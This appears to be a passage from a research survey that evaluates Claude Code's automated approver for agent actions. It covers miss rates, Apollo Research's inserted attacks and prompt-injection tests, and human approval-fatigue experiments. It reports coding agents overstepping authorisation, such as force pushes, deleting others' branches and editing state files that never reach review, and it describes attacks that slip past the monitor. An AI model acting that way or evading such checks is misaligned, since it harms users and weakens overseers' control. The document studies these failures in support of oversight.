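The interval accounts only for chance, not for weaknesses in the test set. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the approver is also better at catching obvious dangers, its true miss rate is higher than 17%. Anthropic used the same set to tune the fast filter and to compare options for what information to give the approver, and systems usually do somewhat better on cases used to tune them than on new ones.

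Anthropic also does not say how many of the 10,000 calls used to measure the false-block rate were reads and project edits, which never reach the approver in normal use. If many were, the approver blocks more than 0.4% of the harmless commands it examines.

In most of the misses that Anthropic looked into, the approver identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as consent. One user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes submitted for review), which the approver could take as permission for a force push even though the user hadn't mentioned one. A developer who tells her agent to "sort out the branch" may therefore have less protection than one who asks only for a bug fix, because her request sounds more like approval. Anthropic tried rewording the approver's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

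### Whether 17% is an improvement

Whether a 17% miss rate is good depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic called auto mode "a substantial improvement" for people who had been skipping all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand.

Both verdicts follow from auto mode's 17% miss rate. Bypass mode has no approver, so it misses every dangerous action, and auto mode misses far fewer. For a hypothetical reviewer who misses 5% of dangerous actions, switching to auto mode would more than triple the miss rate. If the reviewer misses 20%, the test doesn't show whether switching would raise or lower the rate, because 20% is well inside the interval.

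The overall result depends on how many users are in each group. In mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, according to Anthropic. Suppose dangerous attempts are equally common in all sessions, and people in the other three quarters catch every one. The average miss rate is then 25%. Moving everybody to an approver that misses 17% would lower that average, even though it would make three quarters of the sessions less safe.

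The new default in August mainly affected people who had never picked a mode and so were still getting manual prompts, since those who had set bypass mode as their default could keep it. Some of the people affected were the careful reviewers for whom Anthropic had expressed doubts in March. To justify the new default, Anthropic had to show that most people in manual mode were not reviewing carefully, so it ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

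### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic and recommended changes. Anthropic strengthened the approver, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic.

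The unseen attacks make this result more convincing. If the old approver also missed 12% of them, the new one would miss about 8% (half of the attacks the old one missed, plus 2% of those it caught). So the improvement seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic studied.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge. Neither company gives the number of attacks, so outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval. Neither says how the rate of false blocks changed, and an approver can always miss fewer attacks by blocking more actions. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

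Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises several questions that any developer of an approver has to answer. Should the approver stop a risky change when the agent writes it, or only when something runs or publishes it? What counts as authorisation in a task that lasts for days? Where can information safely be sent? How much context should the approver get, given that more context helps it decide but also exposes it to injected instructions? Anthropic's changes partly addressed the last question. The August approver is given a repository's public or private status and, before a command that might discard uncommitted work, the details of that work. The March version had neither, so the results of testing it do not fully describe the approver that became the default.

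Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But in bypass mode, which runs without the approver, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. That is about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. Because the attacks almost never worked even without the approver, the test could hardly show whether the approver helped.

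Zero successes in 720 attempts is also a less precise result than it appears. The attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and the runs are not independent because an attack that fails once will often fail again. If each scenario counts once, zero successes in 72 gives a Wilson interval for the success rate that reaches up to 5%. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models in the test.

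The same evaluation gives clearer evidence about a competing approver, the one in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this approver as a separate agent that reviews only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. According to Anthropic, attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when Codex had full access and in 5.83% under this review. Attacks succeeded often enough with full access for a reduction to be visible, although some of it may come from the sandbox and not the reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so they may already be out of date.

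Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted the argument that constant prompts wear people out, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Trajectory Labs' result of zero. Later in August, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported attacks on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in three or four of five runs. He pointed out that five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they do show that the zero holds only for the scenarios that Trajectory Labs tried.

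### Ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the approver in April 2026 without Anthropic's involvement. They wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs in running software systems: cancelling computing jobs, deleting old stored files, deleting old branches and restarting services. The user's aim was always clear, but the request could leave open which items she meant, how many, or how much was at stake. Items the agent was allowed to change sat next to similar ones it had to leave alone.

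The agent made 253 changes. The researchers listed the permitted targets for each request in advance. A language model used these lists to judge each action. On a sample of 50 actions, the model disagreed with human judges on six. Reversing all six judgements would have changed the overall miss rate by less than two percentage points.

The counts below follow from the totals and rates that Ji and colleagues report.

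| Actions | Dangerous | Missed | Harmless | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined by the approver | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Project file edits, never examined | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The edits in the second row show a weakness in the three tiers. Some files in the test projects recorded the state of a running system, such as a list of active jobs. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for changing that state, it edited the file directly. Claude Code treated this as ordinary coding and never consulted the approver. The agent had only used the nearest available tool and wasn't trying to evade review. Anthropic exempts such edits because of version control, but that offers less protection when a file controls a running system, because the damage may happen before anyone reviews the change.

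The artificial environment lacked some commands, so edits of this kind may be rarer in practice. They also explain only part of the result. The approver missed 70% of the dangerous actions among those that weren't edits. If it had examined every edit and missed the same share of the dangerous ones, the overall miss rate would still have been 70%.

The approver seemed to respond more to the size of an operation than to whether the user had authorised it. It missed 94% of dangerous actions when the request concerned a single named target and 78% when it covered a wide selection. Ji and colleagues treat this pattern as exploratory because the mix of jobs also differed between these groups, but it fits the approver's design. A command to delete twenty branches looks risky, while a command to delete one looks routine even if the branch belongs to somebody else, because the approver cannot detect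 who owns it.

When the stakes were higher, the approver blocked more actions, both correctly and incorrectly. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but its false-block rate rose from 9% to 35%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm high-risk actions instead of refusing them. That would bring back some permission prompts, though far fewer than in manual mode.

### Effects that the command does not show

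Even a precise request can lead to harm if a command does something that its text does not reveal. In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of dealing with this. The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives a model a short report of what changed. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and restores the earlier state if it refuses.

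The tests used two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, contains 682 tasks in which a careless response to a development request would do harm. The other set has 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks the agent to run also deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these has a "safe twin", with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Approval method | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
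|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the identical command in 3.9% of the safe twins, so it could not tell them apart. A stricter approver does not solve this. When Wu and colleagues gave Caper's model the full conversation but no report of the effects, it prevented much more harm but also blocked the command in 61.8% of the safe twins.

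The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent, software and approver model. The figures without an approver come from different software, so comparing them with auto mode's figures does not isolate the approver's effect. The Wilson intervals on SABER also overlap, at 12.2% to 18.0% for auto mode and 16.6% to 23.1% without an approver.

These results do not directly measure Anthropic's product. Wu and colleagues kept Claude Code's rules and two-stage procedure but ran the approver on an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. They also designed both Caper and the hidden-harm tasks, which suit a method that watches what commands do. However, an approver that receives only the text of commands has no basis for telling identical ones apart, whichever model it runs on.

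Caper also has limits. Restoring a workspace does not undo a sent email or a payment, so the researchers disconnected their test workspaces from the network. A tool might also behave differently another time. Neither set of tasks includes an attacker who adapts to Caper.

### Why the miss rates differ

The share of dangerous actions that an approver misses depends heavily on which ones it faces. An approver that misses 10% of obviously dangerous actions and 70% of ambiguous ones would miss 16% overall if one dangerous action in ten were ambiguous, and 70% if all of them were. Figures close to Anthropic's 17% and Ji and colleagues' 70% could therefore both be correct for the same approver. Ji and colleagues make the same point and do not present their result as a refutation of Anthropic's.

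Their requests were deliberately difficult, but vague requests are common in real work. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a later study with the same first author, found that several kinds of agents went beyond what users had authorised when instructions for operating software left out details. A team whose developers write short, vague requests should expect more frequent dangerous attempts, and probably a higher miss rate, than one whose developers name every target.

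The tests also differ in how an action came to count as dangerous.

| Test | Source of the dangerous actions | Basis for calling them dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, overeager actions | Agents in employees' sessions | An employee refused the action, or someone flagged it later |
| Apollo Research | Attacks inserted into real sessions | The testers wrote them to be harmful |
| Ji and colleagues | An agent given ambiguous requests | The target was not on a list of permitted ones |
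| Wu and colleagues, hidden harm | Tools with a concealed effect | A protected file was missing or damaged at the end |

Anthropic's labels depend on somebody noticing a problem, so they are biased towards visible dangers. Labels based on a list of permitted targets also cover errors that nobody notices, but they may include actions that a real user would not have minded. The better choice for a team depends on whether it cares about every breach of a request or only those that someone would object to.

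Wu and colleagues also calculate their rates differently from the others, as shares of all tasks, including those in which the agent never tried anything harmful. If an agent attempts harm in 20 of 100 tasks and the approver misses 15 of those attempts, 15% of the tasks end in harm, but the miss rate is 75%. Auto mode's 14.8% on SABER is therefore not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

The exempt tiers affect some tests much more than others. A developer improving an approver can use its miss rate on the actions it examines, but a team deciding whether to adopt auto mode needs the miss rate for all dangerous actions, including those in the exempt tiers that the approver never examines. The team can estimate that rate by checking which live systems its agents could change through an ordinary project file.

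### How people respond to the new setting

A recorded session is poor evidence of what would have happened after a different decision. For example, the approver might block the twelfth action in a session where a person had allowed it. The agent chose the recorded thirteenth action after the twelfth had run, so replaying it doesn't show what the agent would do after a refusal. Simulations such as those of Wu and colleagues avoid this problem, because the agent receives the reason for a block and can try something else.

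These tests still leave out the developer. In real use, she may respond to a blocked force push by explicitly authorising it, and the block then helps only if she checks the branch first. After several false blocks, she may authorise the next action without much thought or switch to bypass mode. Ji and colleagues' approver blocked nearly a third of the harmless commands it examined, which could easily provoke such reactions, but their test had no users and so could not measure them.

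Tests on recorded and simulated actions cannot show whether fewer interruptions lead a user to assign longer tasks or write less precise requests, because the testers chose the tasks and actions.

The change also affects how Anthropic can test later versions. Some of its 52 overeager actions were found because an employee refused a permission prompt. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for its own staff, who now see far fewer prompts. New cases will have to come mostly from people or programs that detect the damage afterwards, and mistakes with little visible effect will be the hardest to find that way.

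## Experiments that plant a dangerous request before a human approver

Experimenters can also test the person whom the automated approver replaces. They insert a command they know to be dangerous among the person's ordinary permission prompts and record whether the person refuses it. Anthropic's case for changing Claude Code's default in August 2026 relies heavily on such an experiment.

### One planted command for each of 1,053 testers

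Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the agent's real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

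The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 planted commands (13.6%), while the automated approver blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The 95% Wilson intervals are 11.6% to 15.8% for the testers and 87.0% to 90.7% for the approver, so chance cannot explain the gap.

Anthropic also reports that the approver blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the approver allowed. The other cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

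| | Approver blocked | Approver allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the approver judged the same commands, so neither had an easier set, and the paired data show how far their catches overlap. Based on the totals alone, the testers could have refused anywhere from none to all of the 116 commands that the approver allowed. A rule that stops a command whenever either objects could therefore have stopped anywhere from 937 to all 1,053 commands. The table shows that it would have stopped 943 (89.6%), six more than the approver alone. To gain those six, a team would have to bring back every permission prompt.

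People were worse at catching the planted commands that the model approver missed. They refused 5% of these (6 of 116), compared with 15% of the ones it blocked (137 of 937). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Perhaps some planted commands looked less dangerous than others to both people and the model.

In a popular compromise, the approver asks the user about a suspicious command instead of blocking it. The command is then stopped only if both the approver and the user object. In the table, both objected 137 times. If testers had answered these questions as they answered ordinary prompts, the compromise would have cut the catch rate from 89% to 13%. People may be much more careful when they see few prompts, but the study did not test this.

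Anthropic does not say how many different commands it planted. If the testers shared a small set, the approver judged the same few cases repeatedly, and the interval for its miss rate should be wider. The company also does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused or how many the approver would have blocked in the same sessions, so the study compares misses but not false blocks.

### Did the testers get tired?

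Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The approver's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' drop looks like approval fatigue, which Anthropic describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

But fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the result. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had all kept to that rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, still far fewer than the approver's 937. Some testers may already have had a habit of approving commands from everyday use of similar tools, which a single session cannot reveal.

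Each tester saw one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have worked faster or had tasks that produced more prompts. Suppose careful testers always refuse 30% of dangerous commands and hasty ones always refuse 5%. If careful testers make up 48% of the early group and none of the late group, the catch rate falls from 17% to 5% without any change in anyone's attention. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of each planted command at random. The approver's flat rate suggests that the late commands were not more deceptive, but it doesn't rule out differences between the testers.

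Fatigue and habit also call for different remedies. A tired approver should do better after a break. Someone who has learned that "yes" is nearly always the right answer may keep approving after a break, but she might start reading again if a prompt looks different or if she learns that she has just missed a dangerous one. A trial could separate the two effects by giving some participants a break and others a warning after the fortieth prompt, then planting a dangerous command soon afterwards.

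### Rare targets in other inspection work

The testers may also have missed the command because they had no reason to expect one. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects, answer "nothing there" more quickly and raise fewer false alarms.

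Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the effect among experts at work. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, so half of the cases they saw were positive. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in routine work than in the later session. The design is close to Anthropic's, except that these professionals were doing their real jobs and the planted cases were mixed with those of real patients.

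A browser game gives a rough idea of how people judge an agent's commands when they do expect danger. Players approve or deny commands against the clock, and about 34% of the commands are threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports more than 40,000 games and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed a third of the threats, but players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. By comparison, Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that the company calls clearly dangerous. The two groups differed in more than how often they saw threats, since the players had chosen to play and had no work to finish. Still, the game suggests that many people can recognise such commands when they are looking for them.

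Expecting danger also made players refuse harmless work. In 45% of cases, they blocked a routine command that clears old build output. Just over a third of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. A company could probably get its users to catch more threats by warning them constantly, but they would also block more safe commands.

The game also provides some evidence of declining attention. Among players who had completed the same number of commands, the miss rate fell at first and then rose towards the end. Grouping players this way avoids comparing long sessions with short ones. But a game lasts only about ten decisions, and scalex.dev suggests that the running clock may have caused the late mistakes.

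Reviewers can miss problems even when problems are common. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study of scientific peer review in which researchers planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for a medical journal. On average, the reviewers found only about three of the nine errors, even though finding errors was their whole task.

Airport software routinely projects pictures of guns and bombs onto X-ray images of real bags. When a screener finds one of these threats, the software immediately tells her it was fictional. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airports do this to make targets more common, give screeners feedback and measure their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that screeners whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial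 training.

A team could plant commands in the same way among the prompts its developers review, but it would have to choose between measuring how well they normally review and helping them improve. To measure normal reviewing, it should plant commands rarely and delay the feedback, since each one a developer discovers makes her more suspicious. To improve reviewing, it should plant them often and give feedback promptly, but its scores would then no longer describe normal behaviour. Planted commands might not improve reviewing, either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over double screening, in which two readers check each image.

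### How many more attempts would cancel the benefit?

As the expected-harm calculation showed, a rise in dangerous attempts can cancel the benefit of a better catch rate. With the study's figures, automated approval produces less uncaught harm as long as dangerous attempts per session rise by a factor of less than

testers' miss rate / approver's miss rate = 86.4% / 11.0% ≈ 7.8.

With human approval, 100 dangerous attempts would lead to about 86 harmful actions. With the automated approver, it would take about 784 attempts to produce the same number of harmful actions, about 7.8 times as many as with human approval. Allowing for chance in the paired data, the 95% interval for this ratio is roughly 6.6 to 9.3.

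The break-even point hardly depends on when testers saw the planted command, at about 7.5 for their early catch rate and 8.6 for their late one. It depends much more on the reviewer and the kind of action under review. The next table combines three possible human miss rates with three miss rates for the approver: the 11% from this study, the 17% that Anthropic measured on actions by overeager agents, and the 70% that Ji and colleagues found with ambiguous requests.

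| People miss | Approver misses 11% | Approver misses 17% | Approver misses 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86.4% | 7.8 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Where the figure is below 1, automated approval does more harm even if the agent attempts nothing extra. The 50% and 20% rows are hypothetical. Nobody has measured how many of the actions behind the second and third columns the 1,053 testers would have caught, and the testers might have missed nearly all of them.

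The break-even point of 7.8 is also correct only if both kinds of review let through equally severe actions and people undo the same share of the damage afterwards. If half of the harm remained after this cleanup under manual review but three quarters remained under auto mode, the break-even point would fall to 5.2. If the actions missed by auto mode's approver were also three times as severe on average, it would fall to 1.7. The calculation also assumes that every dangerous action reaches the approver, but auto mode lets ordinary project edits through without review.

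On the other hand, the break-even calculation assumes that people in manual mode see every dangerous command. Many have written rules that let whole classes of commands run without a prompt, so their real protection is weaker and the break-even point is higher. The study can't show whether the number of attempts rises, because every tester faced exactly one.

### From a test environment to a developer's own project

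The testers weren't risking their own code. Approving a command that wipes a directory may even be sensible in an environment made for a study, since it can do no lasting damage. The testers were also new to the code, so they were less likely than its owner to notice that a command didn't belong to the task. Both differences could make the testers look worse than developers at work.

Knowing about the evaluation may have made the approvers more careful than usual, or it may have led them to trust the organisers to keep them out of trouble. The planted command was probably not unfairly rare. One dangerous prompt in a session of 50 is 2%, and dangerous prompts may well be rarer than that in ordinary work, where approvers would then miss a larger share of them because of the prevalence effect.

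Giving each person a single command also can't show how much people differ in reliability. A catch rate of 13.6% could mean that everyone is careless most of the time, or that about one tester in seven is reliable and the rest never look. In the second case, a team could send risky approvals to its reliable reviewers. In the browser game, 35% of players caught every threat and 7% approved every prompt, which suggests that people differ widely.

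It is also unclear how much the testers knew. Anthropic calls them professional testers, but in a chart caption that Willison quotes, it calls them paid developers. Anthropic could have shown them the planted command again after the session and asked what it would do, to separate those who did not understand it from those who did not read it. Anthropic also chose the commands, tested its own product and published a summary in the announcement of the change that the study supports. Outsiders would need the commands, the instructions and the answers to harmless prompts to check the result.

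These objections cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on its direction. The testers would have needed to catch about six and a half times as many commands to match the approver. Even if developers working in their own projects caught four times as many as the testers did, they would stop 54%, compared with the approver's 89%. But the planted commands may have favoured the approver. A dangerous command pasted into an unrelated task is easier to recognise than one that arises from a vague request, and the approver has done worse on ambiguous commands in other tests.

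Some harmful commands also look ordinary, and even a fully rested reviewer would approve many of them. In the browser game, players approved a command called "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time, although the history just above the prompt showed that the script behind it sent data to an outside server. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for users to judge the action's effects (some reports involve both).

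Anthropic can cite the 97% approval rate in real projects as further support, but that rate is little evidence of how many dangerous requests users catch. It does show that users nearly always approve, and under those conditions approval becomes a habit and vigilance drops. But if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts and someone who never reads them approves 100%. The 3% that users refuse might include most of the dangerous commands or hardly any.

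*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that people may repeatedly approve requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, and that vendors should not treat repeated approval as evidence that users want the decision automated. Someone under pressure may approve commands that worry her, and neither a shorter session nor a clearer prompt would fix that.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the result extends to people's own work. It surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. These developers cared about their projects but did not give every approval prompt the same care. However, the sample is not representative and the answers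 are self-reported. The 61% would also include someone who often approved only one low-risk type of action without close review.

### The groups that the study left out

The experiment compares a person who answers every prompt with a program that works alone. Many teams would prefer a mix, in which the program handles routine commands and refers the few doubtful ones to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this risk-adaptive screening and describes it as the only approach that claims both low fatigue and high security. The paper found no production system that used it.

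The results of the closest test so far are only modestly encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on all 18 actions, while another saw only the 10 that a model had escalated, including all seven unrequested ones.

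People who saw everything approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions, and those who saw only the escalated ones approved 46.1%. The difference is small enough that it could be chance, but the results don't suggest that fewer prompts made people stricter. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the study does not show what filtering would do in a long coding session. More than 80% of each group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, so some participants may have welcomed the extra actions.

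Participants in a third group wrote their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan cannot say why, because participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a survey of users' confidence would not have revealed the weaker protection.

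Anthropic's study also didn't include trained reviewers. Someone who knows which commands are dangerous and has no deadline of her own might catch far more than 13.6%. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people to recognise signs of fatigue and rotating them through the task. Evidence from other fields is less promising. The radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare, despite their expertise, and *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes mixed results from trials of ways to improve peer review.

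The study also did not include people watching a session in auto mode, which is the situation the new default creates. A watcher gets no prompt, but she may notice a harmful action and interrupt the agent or repair the damage. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) offers a model for studying this group. Each participant did eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing the browser agent Operator. The sites contained planted dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. Participants did not know the study was about these designs.

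A fuller experiment would assign developers at random to four groups:

- those who answer every prompt
- those who answer only the prompts that the approver finds doubtful, with its reasons
- trained reviewers who answer every prompt for somebody else's session
- those who watch a session in auto mode and can interrupt it

The sessions would use copies of the developers' repositories, with fake credentials and no connection to live systems. Before each session, experimenters would randomly choose where to plant any dangerous command, and many sessions would have none. Some commands would be plainly destructive, some would go beyond what a vague request had asked for, and some would hide their effects in a script. Each would have a harmless counterpart, so that the trial measured how often developers blocked harmless commands as well as how often they approved dangerous ones.

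In the watching group, experimenters would sometimes make the approver allow a planted command. The command would have to run inside the copy to give the developer something to notice and repair. The main result for every group would be the share of planted commands whose damage remained when the developer declared the work finished.

Such a trial would not have to be larger than Anthropic's. With one planted command per person, about 185 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the human catch rate from 13.6% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. Four groups would need about 740 people. Comparing the types of command within each group would require more people. Planting several commands per person would only partly replace recruiting more people, because those who have caught one command will be looking for the next.

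## Studies of how people monitor, steer and review agents

The testers in Anthropic's experiment only had to answer prompts. A developer working in auto mode sees few prompts, but she can still set limits before the agent starts, agree on a plan, watch the agent, interrupt it, and check the result. Three laboratory studies and two pieces of fieldwork have examined how people do these things. People often felt confident in the agent's work after checks that could not have revealed what was wrong with it.

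### The work that remains without permission prompts

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used coding agents for work every day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes four kinds of oversight work: control in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring while it runs, and review afterwards.

Developers can control an agent in advance by configuring its autonomy. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another maintained a file of standing instructions. A third used the default mode and had barely looked at the configuration. A fourth had little say because another team had set up the agent and probably chosen its model. Other people had largely decided how much the last two developers' agents could do alone.

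Developers planned with the agent mainly to save themselves trouble later. They split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately, and some wrote the most important lines of code themselves.

The developers rarely watched the agent work. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. Interrupting the agent was also less useful than it sounds. One developer found that a straying agent did not recover after receiving the right context, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Refusing a permission prompt stops one action, but a restart can discard all the agent's work on the task, which gives people a reason to let a doubtful run continue.

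Developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. Two of them said they had to review the code again after every correction, because the agent might change other parts of it while fixing the first problem.

These jobs can't simply replace one another. Suppose the agent in the earlier example force-pushes its date-parser fix and deletes a colleague's commit. A rule against force pushes would stop the command, and someone watching might notice it. Someone reviewing the parser would find nothing wrong, because the parser works and the lost commit isn't part of the code under review.

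Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers watched so little because they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. People who hand over a day's work might behave differently. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviewer asked explicitly about the time before, during and after a run, so the four kinds of work partly reflect the questions.

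### A billing error that passed the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study of how people review a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six short programming tasks with the agent. The agent wrote one function per task and changed the file without asking for approval. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They could move on only after the code passed a set of automatic checks. The researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

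Two of each person's six tasks came with correct code. In two others, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed to the problem. The remaining two had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but still passed the checks.

In one task, the function had to add up each member's charges. Approved charges count towards the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges have no effect. The silent defect made the code ignore refunds, as if they were cancelled charges. The table applies this rule to some invented amounts.

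| Test that a participant might run | Correct total | Total from the defective code | Does the test reveal the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $40 charge | $40 | $40 | No |
| A $40 charge and a cancelled $25 charge | $40 | $40 | No |
| A $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 | Yes |

Someone could pass the automatic checks, run the first two tests, ask the agent to review its own code and confidently hand in the work. All her tests would have given the right answer only because none of them included a refund. To find the defect, she would have to run something like the third test, or read the lines that handle refunds and notice that they subtract nothing.

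Across all six tasks, participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The easiest defect was in the billing task, where nine of 12 people fixed it. The hardest was in a task about merging overlapping class times. The code treated two classes as overlapping when one began at the moment the other ended, and only one person in 12 fixed it. Average confidence was high in both tasks, at 4.50 out of 5 for billing and 4.08 for class times.

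### Activity, confidence and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that a test might measure. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see them do, such as reading code or running tests. Effective oversight means that they found and fixed the planted defect.

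Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their effectiveness. They failed to fix 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through the study, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks then fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher on the task where they fixed the defect. But they gave the ratings after finishing, so finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough. The ratings were also useful only for comparing the same person's work across tasks, because people who generally rated themselves high did not check more than those who rated themselves low.

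Activity was also a poor predictor of whether people fixed the defect. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something beyond the required checks. Those who fixed the defect typed no faster and moved the cursor no more than those who missed it. They spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for the others, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A company that judged oversight by clicks and keystrokes could mistake its most careful reviewers for idle ones. Neither eye movements nor smartwatch measurements reliably distinguished successful reviews from failed ones.

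Programming skill helped participants fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of those they met, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a team's heaviest users of agents are not necessarily its best reviewers.

### Measuring whether a check could have found the fault

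The researchers also traced how far each person got towards fixing the silent defect. The counts below follow from their figures.

| How the task ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| The person made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The person tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| The person obtained evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
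| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The person fixed the defect after targeted checks | 26 |
| The person fixed it another way, for example by reading the code directly | 2 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the person never had evidence that could have revealed the defect. These people needed a different check, because the results were correct and reading them more carefully would not have helped.

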